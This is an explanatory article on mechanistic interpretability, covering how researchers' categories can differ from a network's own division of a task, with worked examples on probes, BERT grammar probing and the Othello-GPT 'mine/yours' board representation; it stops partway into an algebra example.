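# When Researchers Divide a Task Differently from the Model They Study

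## What it means for a model to divide up a task

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network's outputs are good. Developers choose the procedure and the data but not the intermediate steps the trained network takes, and they usually do not know what those steps are. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify them by recording and altering what the network computes between input and output.

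Researchers cannot study a large network all at once, so they need a decomposition, a division of the task or of the network into parts that they can study separately. They also bring an ontology, the set of categories and distinctions that a person or a model uses to describe its domain. A linguist examining a language model will look for nouns, verbs and tenses. But training selects only for good outputs, which many different divisions of a task can produce. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that image classifiers tend to recognise elephants more by the texture of their hide than by their shape, and that some have identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them in photographs.

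### The parts of a transformer and the tools for studying it

Most of this research concerns transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's, and blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each position separately. An activation is the list of numbers the network computes at one point while processing an input.

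The residual stream is the list of numbers at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), expresses the stream after any layer as the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the attention modules and MLP blocks so far. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can ask what a single component added to it.

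A list of a thousand numbers is also a point in a space of a thousand dimensions. A direction is a line in that space along which some property varies, such as a sentence's politeness. Nothing in the residual stream singles out the individual coordinates, so a property may lie along any line, and someone who inspects the coordinates one at a time may miss it. Researchers use the word "feature" both for a property that a network represents internally and for the unit that a method reports as representing it.

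Researchers commonly find a direction in one of two ways. The first is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. For example, they might label sentences as past or present tense, record the activations, and fit the classifier to the labels. A linear probe, the usual kind, takes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, and the weights give a direction. The second method, the difference in means, subtracts the average activation of one group of examples from the average of another.

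Other tools change the network's computation instead of only recording it. Steering adds a direction to the activations to see how the output changes. Ablation removes or neutralises a part of the network to see whether the output depends on it. Patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another.

### Three kinds of mismatch

An assumed split is a distinction that researchers draw but the model does not use. Similarly, a dinner guest putting away the cutlery may wonder whether salad forks and dinner forks go in different places, when the household keeps all its forks in one compartment.

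Conversely, a missed split is a distinction that the model makes between things researchers had treated as the same. Similarly, Russian has separate common words for light blue and dark blue, and an English speaker who sorts both under "blue" will miss the distinction. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, compares the way a network's internal layers may partition their inputs to the way languages partition the same palette of colour chips more or less finely.

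Two sets of categories are cross-cutting when they divide the same cases along different lines, so that neither set is a subdivision of the other. For example, a bookshop shelves its books by subject, and a removal firm packs them by size. Each subject includes large and small books, and each box holds books on several subjects. Dividing the subjects more finely would not sort the books by size.

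These mismatches are hard to notice because the tools return a result whether or not the researcher's division of the task matches the model's. A probe is trained to separate the categories the researcher labeled, so it can appear to confirm a distinction the model doesn't make. If the model handles two cases separately and the researcher groups them together, a difference in means averages their two directions, and the result may match neither.

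### Readable, used and native

A researcher who reports finding tense in a model's activations could mean that the information is readable, so a probe can recover it. The researcher could also mean that the network uses the information, so later computation depends on it, or that tense is native, one of the units into which the network itself divides the task. A small invented network shows how much these claims can differ.

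The network takes the width w and height h of a rectangle and outputs the perimeter. It has learned to compute two numbers internally, the sum s = w + h and the difference d = w − h, and its output is 2s. For a 3 by 5 rectangle, s = 8, d = −2 and the output is 16. A researcher who expects the network to represent width trains a linear probe to predict w from s and d. The probe is always right, because (s + d)/2 equals w for every rectangle. For the 3 by 5 rectangle, it gives (8 − 2)/2 = 3. The researcher then sets d to 0 without changing s. The decoded width changes from 3 to 4, but the output is still 16.

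The width can be read from the network, but the network does not use it as a unit. Width affects the perimeter only through the sum. Width and sum are cross-cutting categories, since rectangles of width 3 have many different sums and rectangles with a sum of 8 have many different widths.

Other edits would have given the researcher the opposite impression. Steering along the probe's own direction adds equal amounts to s and d. Adding 1 to each raises the decoded width by 1 and the output by 2, as expected if the network stored the width. Ablating that direction changes (s, d) from (8, −2) to (5, −5), and the output falls to 10, the correct answer for a rectangle with height 5 and width 0. Both edits work because they also change s. Raising s by 2 and lowering d by 2 leaves the decoded width at 3, but the output still rises to 20.

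This matters for defining representation. According to *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023), a part of a model represents a concept if it is active when instances of the concept appear, and if removing or manipulating it changes the concept's role in the prediction. The width direction meets both conditions, even though the network has no separate place for width. The conditions test whether information can be read from a part and whether the output depends on that part, but not whether the concept is native to the model.

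An account in terms of w and h also predicts the output correctly under every one of these edits, because the output always equals twice the decoded width plus twice the decoded height. The reason to prefer s is that it is simpler, since it uses one stored number instead of two decoded ones. In 2025 and 2026, researchers disputed whether considerations of this kind single out one correct decomposition of a large network.

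The rectangles also show why a probe and the difference in means can give different directions. Suppose that wider rectangles in the data tend to be taller, with half a unit of extra height for each unit of width. Each extra unit of width then comes with an average rise of 1.5 in s and 0.5 in d. The difference in means points along that line, while the probe still weighs s and d equally. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the probe's direction a filter, the direction from which a concept is easiest to read, and the difference in means a pattern, the direction along which activations move when the concept changes. The pattern may be better for steering. In experiments with true and false statements, *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found that difference-in-means directions classified about as accurately as directions from logistic regression, a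 standard way of training a linear probe, and had more causal influence on the model's outputs.

### The same gaps in trained networks

In a review of probing, *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) observed that early work largely assumed a model uses what a probe finds. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this directly in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained small sentence-reading networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from the simplest of these networks with 82.2% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Probe accuracy was 82.4% when the same network was trained on an equal amount of ordinary data.

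The probe had mostly detected information that came from the networks' starting word vectors, which are lists of numbers learned for each word during earlier training on another task. In a companion experiment on the full, ordinary dataset, the simplest network's score for tense dropped from about 84% to 60% when it started from random vectors instead.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image transformer to count black shapes and found mismatches in both directions between what probes could decode from its activations and what affected its answer. They took an image with two shapes and a copy with one shape erased, then patched the surviving shape's activation at a middle layer from the two-shape run into the one-shape run. The network's answer changed from 1 to 2, even though the surviving shape was identical in both images. Linear probes recovered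 the count poorly from those middle-layer activations. In the final layers, probes read the count from the same positions with over 90% accuracy, but patching there did not change the answer.

The late result is the firmer of the two. When a linear probe performs poorly, it shows only that a weighted sum of the activations can't recover the information. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a case where a nonlinear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than linear ones. The middle layers of the counting network may therefore hold the count in a form that the probe could not detect. Huang and Chang studied a single network on artificial images, and they call their account of how the count moves through it preliminary.

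Language models can show a similar gap for most of their training. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) examined six sizes of Pythia, a family of models with public snapshots from throughout training, at eight training stages each. By the earliest stage, a linear probe could read the target variable almost perfectly at every size. Yet steering along the probe's direction had no effect beyond chance in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and stage, and in four of the others it pushed the answer the wrong way. The edit was deliberately simple, adding one direction at one place, so the result does not show that the models did not use the variable. It is evidence against assuming that a direction that works well for reading a variable will also work well for changing it.

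Tests of use can also mislead. If an ablation changes nothing, the network may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same answer by another route, as Barez and colleagues warn. If it changes something, the researcher still has to work out what the part was doing. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from neuroscience. Temporarily silencing one song region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's singing, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. The sudden loss had disrupted downstream circuits, so the immediate effect was larger than the region's own contribution.

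Their remedy is to state in advance which operation a part performs, and to derive from that which later quantities should change after an edit and which should not. In the rectangle network, if the output depends on s alone, adding 1 to s should raise the output by 2, and changing d should have no effect on it. Both predictions hold. An account with separate units for width and height passes the same test, because setting d to 0 raises the decoded width by 1 and lowers the decoded height by 1, leaving their sum unchanged. These edits therefore cannot distinguish between the two accounts. Hu and colleagues also treat the choice of unit, whether a neuron, a direction or a group of components, as a hypothesis to test.

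### Why researchers start from human categories

The most immediate reason is that a probe needs labels, and people can label only what they have already defined. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that probing finds concepts researchers were already looking for and does not reveal unexpected ones. Large collections of sentences had already been labelled for grammar, which made it an obvious early target.

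People also need explanations they can follow. An engineer can do little with the finding that a model's decision depends on a pattern with no name or description. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have a natural human description, and observe that most interpretability research sticks to concepts people readily understand.

The network's architecture does not provide a better list of parts either. Single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things. Whole layers appear too coarse, and some representations seem to span several layers.

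These reasons have often rested on a belief that networks must acquire human concepts to do human tasks. Freiesleben examined the evidence and found it mixed. Networks can often reuse on one task what they learned on another, which suggests that they pick up some general concepts. But they also fail on images altered too slightly to mislead a person, which suggests that they rely partly on patterns people do not use. Freiesleben concludes that they probably learn both kinds of concepts.

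Sharkey and colleagues describe two approaches. Researchers can start with a role and look for the components that fill it, or they can split the network into components first and then ask what role each one fills. The second approach, which they call reverse engineering, leaves more room for unexpected findings, but researchers still use human categories when they name the components. Räz describes a method that matches neurons to a fixed list of visual concepts, so it cannot find a concept missing from the list. A person who inspects the images instead isn't limited to the list, but has the harder problem of working out which feature of the images a neuron responds to. A neuron that is active on every picture of a plane may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars, and the person can't distinguish the two if all the pictures show planes.

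## 2018–2022: looking for grammar inside language models

Two language models from 2018, ELMo and BERT, were the main subjects of this research. ELMo has one set of layers trained to predict the next word and another trained to predict the previous one. BERT is a transformer that learned mostly by filling in hidden words from the text on either side. Both give every word a vector that depends on its sentence, so "bank" has one vector beside "river" and another beside "loan". Nobody had taught either model grammar, and researchers wanted to know whether the models had learned it anyway.

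Researchers took the list of things to look for from linguistics. Older language software often worked as a pipeline of separate programs. The first marked each word's part of speech, and the next worked out the structure of the sentence. Later ones picked out names of people and places, identified who did what to whom (semantic roles), and matched expressions that refer to the same thing (coreference). Researchers treat the annotators' labels for each step as the correct answers and call them gold labels.

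### The pipeline in BERT's layers

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, reported that BERT's layers follow roughly the order of the old software. They kept BERT's weights fixed and trained a series of probes for each of eight labelling tasks. The first probe in a series had only the starting word vectors, the second could also use layer 1, the third layers 1 and 2, and so on up to layer 24. Each layer's gain, Δ(ℓ), is the rise in the score when the probe gets access to layer ℓ. The "expected layer" for a task is the average layer number, weighted by these gains:

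expected layer = Σ ℓ·Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ), summed from layer 1 upwards

Suppose a probe scores 70 from word vectors alone, 80 with layer 1 and 90 with layer 2, then improves only at layer 6, where it reaches 95. The gains are 10, 10 and 5, and the expected layer is (10 + 20 + 30)/25 = 2.4.

As a second measure, Tenney and colleagues gave one probe all the layers at once and recorded how much weight it learned to put on each. By both measures, parts of speech came earliest, followed by phrases, dependencies (grammatical links between pairs of words), semantic roles and coreference.

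This order holds only on average. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on the early layers labelled Toronto as a city. They changed the label to organisation, which is correct, only after the probes for semantic roles had identified Toronto as the one being beaten. The measure also excludes cases that a probe can label correctly from the word vectors alone, which made up 89% of cases for parts of speech. The early position of parts of speech is therefore based only on the few words that need context.

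Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the result but disputed its interpretation. Tasks differ in how far apart the relevant words are, and longer distances tended to raise the expected layer. Within every range of distances, dependencies had a lower expected layer than names, but the order reversed when the researchers compared dependencies spanning nine or more tokens with names spanning three to five. By varying the mix of distances in each task, they could produce 196 different orderings of seven tasks. Many of those mixes would be unusual in real text, so this does not show that the original order was an accident. But the measure's sensitivity to distance undermines the inference from a task's layer to the kind of linguistic analysis that happens there.

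Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) revisited this question in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* and concluded that the evidence for a pipeline-like separation of layers was inconclusive. Their probe also accounted for token position and differences between training runs, and they found stronger regularities than those tied to layer depth.

### Did the probe find the category or learn it?

A probe is itself a trained model, so with enough labelled examples it may learn to tag parts of speech from word identity alone. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by assigning each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and keeping that tag wherever the word appeared. These assignments follow no linguistic rule, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which tag. They defined selectivity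 as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe tagged real parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and a small neural network with 97.3%. On the random tags, the linear probe scored 71.2% and the neural network 92.8%. Selectivity, the difference between a probe's two accuracies, was therefore 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the neural network, so the neural network's high accuracy on real parts of speech is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

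The control also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers. The first layer gave slightly better part-of-speech accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe that memorises.

Later researchers questioned the assumption behind the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a prompting-based probe predicted random tags with 74.48% accuracy, even though the paper's other tests ranked it as the most selective probe. The paper explains that the model's vectors may still contain the information needed to predict random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) had already proposed an alternative that needs less tuning and scores a probe by how compactly it lets someone transmit the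 labels.

### Removing a category from BERT

High selectivity does not show that the model uses the category. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by removing information about a category from BERT's activations and measuring how well BERT could still predict words. They trained a linear probe for the category, removed the directions it used, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until no linear probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label.

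Deleting many directions will damage a network whatever information they contain, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. The table gives their results for text in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. Its accuracy on this text was about 94% before any deletion.

| Category | Directions deleted (of 768) | Probe accuracy before deletion | Word prediction after deletion | Word prediction after random deletion |
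|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad parts of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Phrase beginnings | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Phrase endings | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Broad parts of speech are the clearest case of a textbook category that BERT uses. The probes could also detect where phrases begin and end, but deleting that information did not lower BERT's accuracy at predicting words. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, deleting phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point.

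The result for dependency labels is much weaker than the fall to 7.1% makes it look. Deleting 738 of 768 directions leaves very little of the activation, and deleting random directions was almost as damaging. With the word hidden, both kinds of deletion gave 4.67% accuracy. Elazar and colleagues conclude that dependency information is important for word prediction, but we can't tell from these figures whether accuracy fell because that information was removed or because of general damage to the activation.

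Deleting the broad part-of-speech categories also affected BERT's accuracy on some kinds of words more than others. When the word was hidden, accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the" and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. Afterward, BERT often put a noun or verb where a function word belonged, such as "rotate" in place of "and".

Elazar and colleagues also deleted categories from one layer at a time. With the word visible, deleting parts of speech did the most harm at layer 11 of 12, whereas the pipeline account places them near the beginning. One reason may be that later layers can repair an early deletion. Probes on subsequent layers recovered most of the information after deletions in the first seven layers, but much less after deletions in higher layers. The experiment is therefore better evidence that BERT still needs parts of speech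 in its late layers than that it does not use them in early ones.

### Asking only for yes or no

All these tests begin with a category that a researcher has chosen. Research on image networks worked the same way. Network Dissection, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares the image regions that activate each neuron with a fixed set of labelled visual concepts. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in 2018, lets users supply their own concept as a set of example images. If the examples show stripes, a linear classifier finds the direction in the network's activations that separates them from random images. The method then measures how often a small step in that direction raises the network's score for a class such as "zebra". Both methods can detect only concepts that someone has supplied.

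In *Asking without Telling*, Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020) designed a probing method called latent subclass learning. It trains a probe on only a yes-or-no question, such as whether a phrase names a specific entity. The training labels do not distinguish people from dates or places.

Internally the probe has 32 unnamed classes, and it gives each phrase a score for every class. It then combines the scores s₁ to s₃₂ into a single probability:

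P(yes) = S / (1 + S), where S = e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^s₃₂

With three classes and scores of 3, −2 and −2, S is about 20.4 and the probability of "yes" is about 0.95. Scores of −2, 3 and −2 give the same probability, so the label rewards a high score in any class. After training, the researchers assign each phrase to its highest-scoring class and compare these groups with the gold labels. If people end up in one class and dates in another, the probe must have found that grouping without training on the gold labels.

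The probe could also put every "yes" in one class. To discourage this, Michael and colleagues added one training term that favours using many classes overall and another that favours a confident choice for each phrase. With only the first term, the probe spread each phrase over nearly all 32 classes, and with only the second, it put everything in one class. With both, it used the equivalent of seven equally common classes for named entities, but its accuracy on the yes-or-no question fell from 96% to 88%.

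Because of these terms, the number of classes depends partly on the researchers. Michael and colleagues also chose the strength of the terms by looking at agreement with the gold labels, so some human guidance remained.

They measured agreement with a score called B-cubed. For each phrase, precision is the share of phrases in its class that have the same gold label, and recall is the share of phrases with its gold label that are in the same class. The score combines the two and equals 1 when the groupings are identical.

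| Gold labels | ELMo | BERT-large | BERT's starting word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Dependencies | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Phrase types | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Semantic roles | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

For comparison, an ordinary probe trained directly on the named-entity labels scored 0.87 on BERT. A crude grouping can score misleadingly well, because putting every example in one class gives perfect recall. This helps explain the score of 0.34 for phrase types from word vectors alone, where the probe put most examples in one class.

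Some categories reappeared clearly. ELMo's classes matched the gold label for people with a score of 0.81, compared with 0.48 for BERT's, which tended to put people together with countries and nationalities. For dates, BERT's classes scored 0.70 and ELMo's scored 0.38. Events, laws and languages scored 0.03 or less in both models.

The probe's classes also differed from the gold labels in ways an ordinary probe would have missed. The annotators had separated cardinal numbers ("three") from ordinals ("third"). In both models, the probe grouped cardinals up to about seven with the ordinals and put larger cardinals elsewhere. The two sets of categories are cross-cutting, so neither is a finer version of the other.

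For semantic roles, the gold labels seem to miss distinctions that the model makes. They use one category, ARG0, for the main doer of an action and another, ARG1, for what the action affects. The probe divided each into several smaller classes. Linguists have also proposed finer roles, because the doer of "eat" and the doer of "know" have little in common. But the broader pattern in the probe's classes also followed word order and distance from the verb, so the classes may reflect position as much as meaning.

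A match with a human category is strong evidence that BERT represents that category, because the probe had no label for it. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss structure that is present, so failing to find a match is only weak evidence that the category is absent. BERT may well distinguish people from countries in a way this probe did not detect.

### Clustering the activations

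In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) looked for clusters in BERT's activations instead of asking a yes-or-no question about a concept chosen in advance. They recorded the activations for about 210,000 word occurrences from news text, then repeatedly merged the closest clusters until 1,000 remained. Annotators examined 279 clusters from the final layer and judged 243 (87%) to be meaningful.

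Far fewer clusters matched the standard grammatical labels. Dalvi and colleagues counted a match when at least 90% of a cluster's words had the same label. By that standard, 30% of the 1,000 clusters matched a part of speech. This rose to 50% when they merged the parts of speech into nine broad types.

One cluster contained decimal numbers used in percentages, such as the 9.6 in "9.6%", and another contained decimal numbers used in sums of money, such as the 9.6 in "9.6 billion Euros". Both kinds get the same part-of-speech tag, cardinal number. Another cluster grouped "Moms" and "Granny" with "housekeeper" and "Nanny", which no grammatical label would have revealed.

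Dalvi and colleagues removed function words such as "the" and "and" before clustering. Elazar and colleagues found that BERT depends on part of speech most for these words, so the clusters may understate the role of grammar.

Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, applied the procedure to every layer of seven models. They compared the clusters with much the same human categories, which covered spelling, capital letters and word meanings as well as grammar. The share of clusters that matched a category ranged from 43.6% in XLNet to 72.4% in XLM-R, a multilingual model. XLM-R breaks words into many short pieces, and a large share of its matches were with strings of letters, so its high figure doesn't mean that it had learned the most grammar. Closer agreement also didn't go with better performance, since XLNet outperforms BERT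 on a standard set of language tasks but matched fewer human categories.

In *Latent Topology Induction for Understanding Contextualized Representations*, Fu and Lapata (2022) fitted 2,000 unlabelled states to BERT's final layer, and 931 matched an existing set of labels. In a control that replaced the learned states with fixed random ones, 841 still matched, which Fu and Lapata attribute to the power of the model they used to fit the states. Annotators found most of the unmatched learned states they examined meaningful, but people are good at finding a theme in a list of words. Neither the label matches nor the annotators' judgements show that BERT uses the groups.

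### What later work kept

Probing for grammar declined after 2022. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers and counted 27 probing studies of BERT-like models in 2022 and 11 in 2023, after Belinkov's critique of the method. BERT accounted for 30% of the results in the review's database, and only 19% of the studies intervened on the model, so the evidence from this period is narrow and mostly observational.

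Researchers kept using control tasks after moving on from the grammatical questions that prompted them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will help it answer directly when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could succeed just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes in the main experiments did better than their controls.

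*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) reused Dalvi and colleagues' clustering procedure to explain individual predictions. From 2023, researchers also used sparse autoencoders to look for a model's units without labels, on a much larger scale.

In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) tested a looser form of the pipeline idea on DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights. They averaged the activations of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech to get a syntax vector, and averaged those of a sentence's translations into six languages to get a meaning vector. Similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers and high in the middle, while similarity between sentences with the same grammar stayed high throughout. Removing the meaning vector barely affected grammatical similarity, but removing the syntax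 vector affected similarity of meaning more strongly. Syntax and meaning are therefore partly separable in the model, but they do not form two successive stages. The researchers chose both categories in advance, so the experiment could not have revealed a division that cuts across them.

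## 2022–2024: small networks whose first explanations were revised

Disputes about BERT's categories were hard to settle because nobody has a complete list of the steps needed to understand English. Some researchers turned to small networks trained on a board game or on algebra, where they knew the rules and could check every answer. Even there, the first explanations had to be revised, although researchers had tested them by altering a network and had seen the effect they predicted.

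### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

Two players play Othello on an 8 by 8 board, using discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The player then turns the trapped discs over, so a single move can change squares on the far side of the board.

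Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was only a list of squares, and the network learned to predict the next one. It was never given a board, a colour or a rule. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising particular games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible openings, removed every game that began with it and retrained the network.

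Li and colleagues then trained probes to report whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares at every layer, not much better than their error rates of 26.7% to 28.9% on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer, was wrong on only 1.7% of squares at the best layer. Its error rate on the same layer of an untrained network was 26.2%, so the probe could not have worked out the board from the moves by itself. They concluded that Othello-GPT keeps track of the board and stores it in a nonlinear form.

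To test whether the network uses this information, they picked a square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output changed to a different colour for that square. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each move wrongly included or left out as an error. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.23 to 0.22. They also worked for boards that no legal game can reach, where errors fell from 1.76 to 0.18. Edits based on the linear probes gave worse results than no edit.

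### Mine and yours instead of black and white

In 2023, Nanda took up the puzzle in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* because most interpretability tools assume that a network stores properties along directions, and a nonlinear representation of the board would have challenged that assumption. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, had predicted that the probe was computing the colours from some simpler linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, had expected the representation to be truly nonlinear.

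Nanda noticed that some neurons were active on every other move. One of them seemed to detect a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and the opposite colors on even-numbered moves. Othello-GPT predicts both players' moves, and the two conditions are the same from the point of view of the player about to move. The neuron always detects the opponent's disc on D1 and the player's own disc on E2.

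Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled every square of the Othello board as mine, yours or empty, where "mine" means that the disc belongs to the player about to move. Linear probes for these labels reached 99.6% accuracy. On the same network, linear probes for black, white and empty reached at most 75.0%, and nonlinear probes at most 98.7%.

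The labels matter because a disc's colour, coded as +1 for black and −1 for white, is the product m × t. Here m is +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") and −1 if it belongs to the opponent ("yours"), and t is +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is.

| About to move | t | Disc is | m | Colour | m × t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +1 | Mine | +1 | Black | +1 |
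| Black | +1 | Yours | −1 | White | −1 |
| White | −1 | Mine | +1 | White | −1 |
| White | −1 | Yours | −1 | Black | +1 |

Suppose the network stores m and t along two directions. A linear probe computes αm + βt + c, where α, β and c are fixed numbers, and outputs black when the result is positive. In the two black rows, the results are α + β + c and −α − β + c, which add up to 2c. The results in the two white rows also add up to 2c. To get every row right, 2c would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible.

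If the four cases are equally common, colour doesn't correlate with m or t. A difference in means also fails to separate the colours, because black and white cases both average m = 0, t = 0.

The difficulty disappears once t is fixed, because colour equals m when black is about to move and −m when white is. This matches Nanda's earlier finding that a linear probe for colour was nearly perfect when trained on only the odd or only the even moves, and worked reasonably well on the other moves once its output was reversed.

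A nonlinear probe can do the multiplication itself. Its hidden units typically apply ReLU, which outputs the input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If one unit receives m + t and another receives −m − t, their outputs add up to 2 when m and t agree and to 0 when they differ. Subtracting 1 gives m × t. Nanda guessed that the original probe had learned something like this. The comparison with an untrained network could not reveal it, because an untrained network does not provide m for the probe to multiply.

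The labels black/white and mine/yours cut across each other, because the player to move has the black discs on some moves and the white discs on others. Li and colleagues had found a real representation of the board in the network, but they wrongly described its occupied squares as black or white instead of mine or yours.

### Why the first edits had worked

The new labels also made the network easier to edit. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction for one square to the residual stream at each layer. Over 1,000 test positions, this reduced the average number of errors from 2.723 to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the earlier nonlinear method.

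Both accounts passed the causal test almost equally well because each edit is made at a single move, when the player to move is already fixed. If black is about to move, turning a white disc black is the same change as turning "yours" into "mine", so a successful edit doesn't show which description the network uses. The original method also computed a new edit for every position, so it could push the activations one way on odd moves and the opposite way on even moves.

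A better test would have applied one fixed "black" direction on both odd and even moves. The failed edits with linear probes came close to this, but they could have failed either because the model represented the board nonlinearly or because the probes were trained on the wrong labels.

Other evidence also supports the labels "mine" and "yours". Some attention heads attend only to earlier moves by the player about to move, and others only to the opponent's, so each head switches between odd and even positions from one move to the next. The rules of Othello are also the same for both colours, so a network using these labels needs to learn the rules only once.

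Nanda and colleagues also found a category that the relabelling had not covered. Linear probes could identify the discs that the latest move had turned over, with an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of about 97%. When they removed that property from a square's representation, the network's prediction errors fell from 1.686 to 0.486, measured against the board without that flip. They had not expected the network to represent flipped discs separately.

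They took the episode as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model, but doubted that linearity alone could identify the natural categories. A network that predicts gravity might contain a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One researcher might call this a nonlinear representation of distance, and another a linear representation of squared distance, the quantity that appears in Newton's law.

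### How far the board explains the moves

From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer of Othello-GPT than the correct board. The opposite order would be expected if the network always computed the board first and then used it to find the moves. They suggest that the network has simpler rules for late positions, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Yet editing the network's internal representation of the board still worked on these positions, reducing the average number of errors from 1.988 to 0.112. The network appears to have more than one way of computing legal moves, and a successful edit to one does not rule out another.

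Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, confirmed the relabelling on networks they trained themselves. In an eight-layer network, linear probes reached at most 75.8% accuracy for the old labels and 99.5% for the new ones. But edits influenced the predictions mainly when made in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had no effect, although probe accuracy there was close to its highest.

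They also trained much smaller networks. One with a single layer and a single attention head still predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. In one-layer networks, linear probes could read much of the board, but editing the board representation did not change the next move in the expected way, so the networks were not using what the probes read. A four-layer network with one head per layer behaved like the larger network.

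The two groups disagree about late positions, perhaps because their methods differed. Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time and averaged over 50 games, while Nanda and colleagues edited every layer in 1,000 positions. Later layers may restore the original board after an edit to a single layer.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, asked whether the finding depends on one architecture. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, BART, T5 and LLaMA-2. After training on the full set of random games, each predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. They then learned a linear map from one model's final activations to another's, rather than training probes for the board. After mapping, activations from GPT-2 and BART had a similarity of 93.1 out of 100. Some pairs matched less well, such as BART and T5, which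 scored 69.2 on games between human players.

This is good evidence that different models learn related structure. It does not show whether colour or ownership better describes the activations, because the map aligns whole activations regardless of how they are labelled.

### Networks that combine shuffles

The second dispute concerned a task from algebra. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements to produce an element of the set. One element leaves every element it is combined with unchanged, every element has an inverse that undoes it, and the result of combining a longer sequence does not depend on which neighbouring pair is combined first.

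The six ways of rearranging three cards form a group. Doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the six, but the order matters. If the cards start as A, B, C, swapping the first two and then the last two gives B, C, A. Doing the same swaps in the opposite order gives C, A, B.

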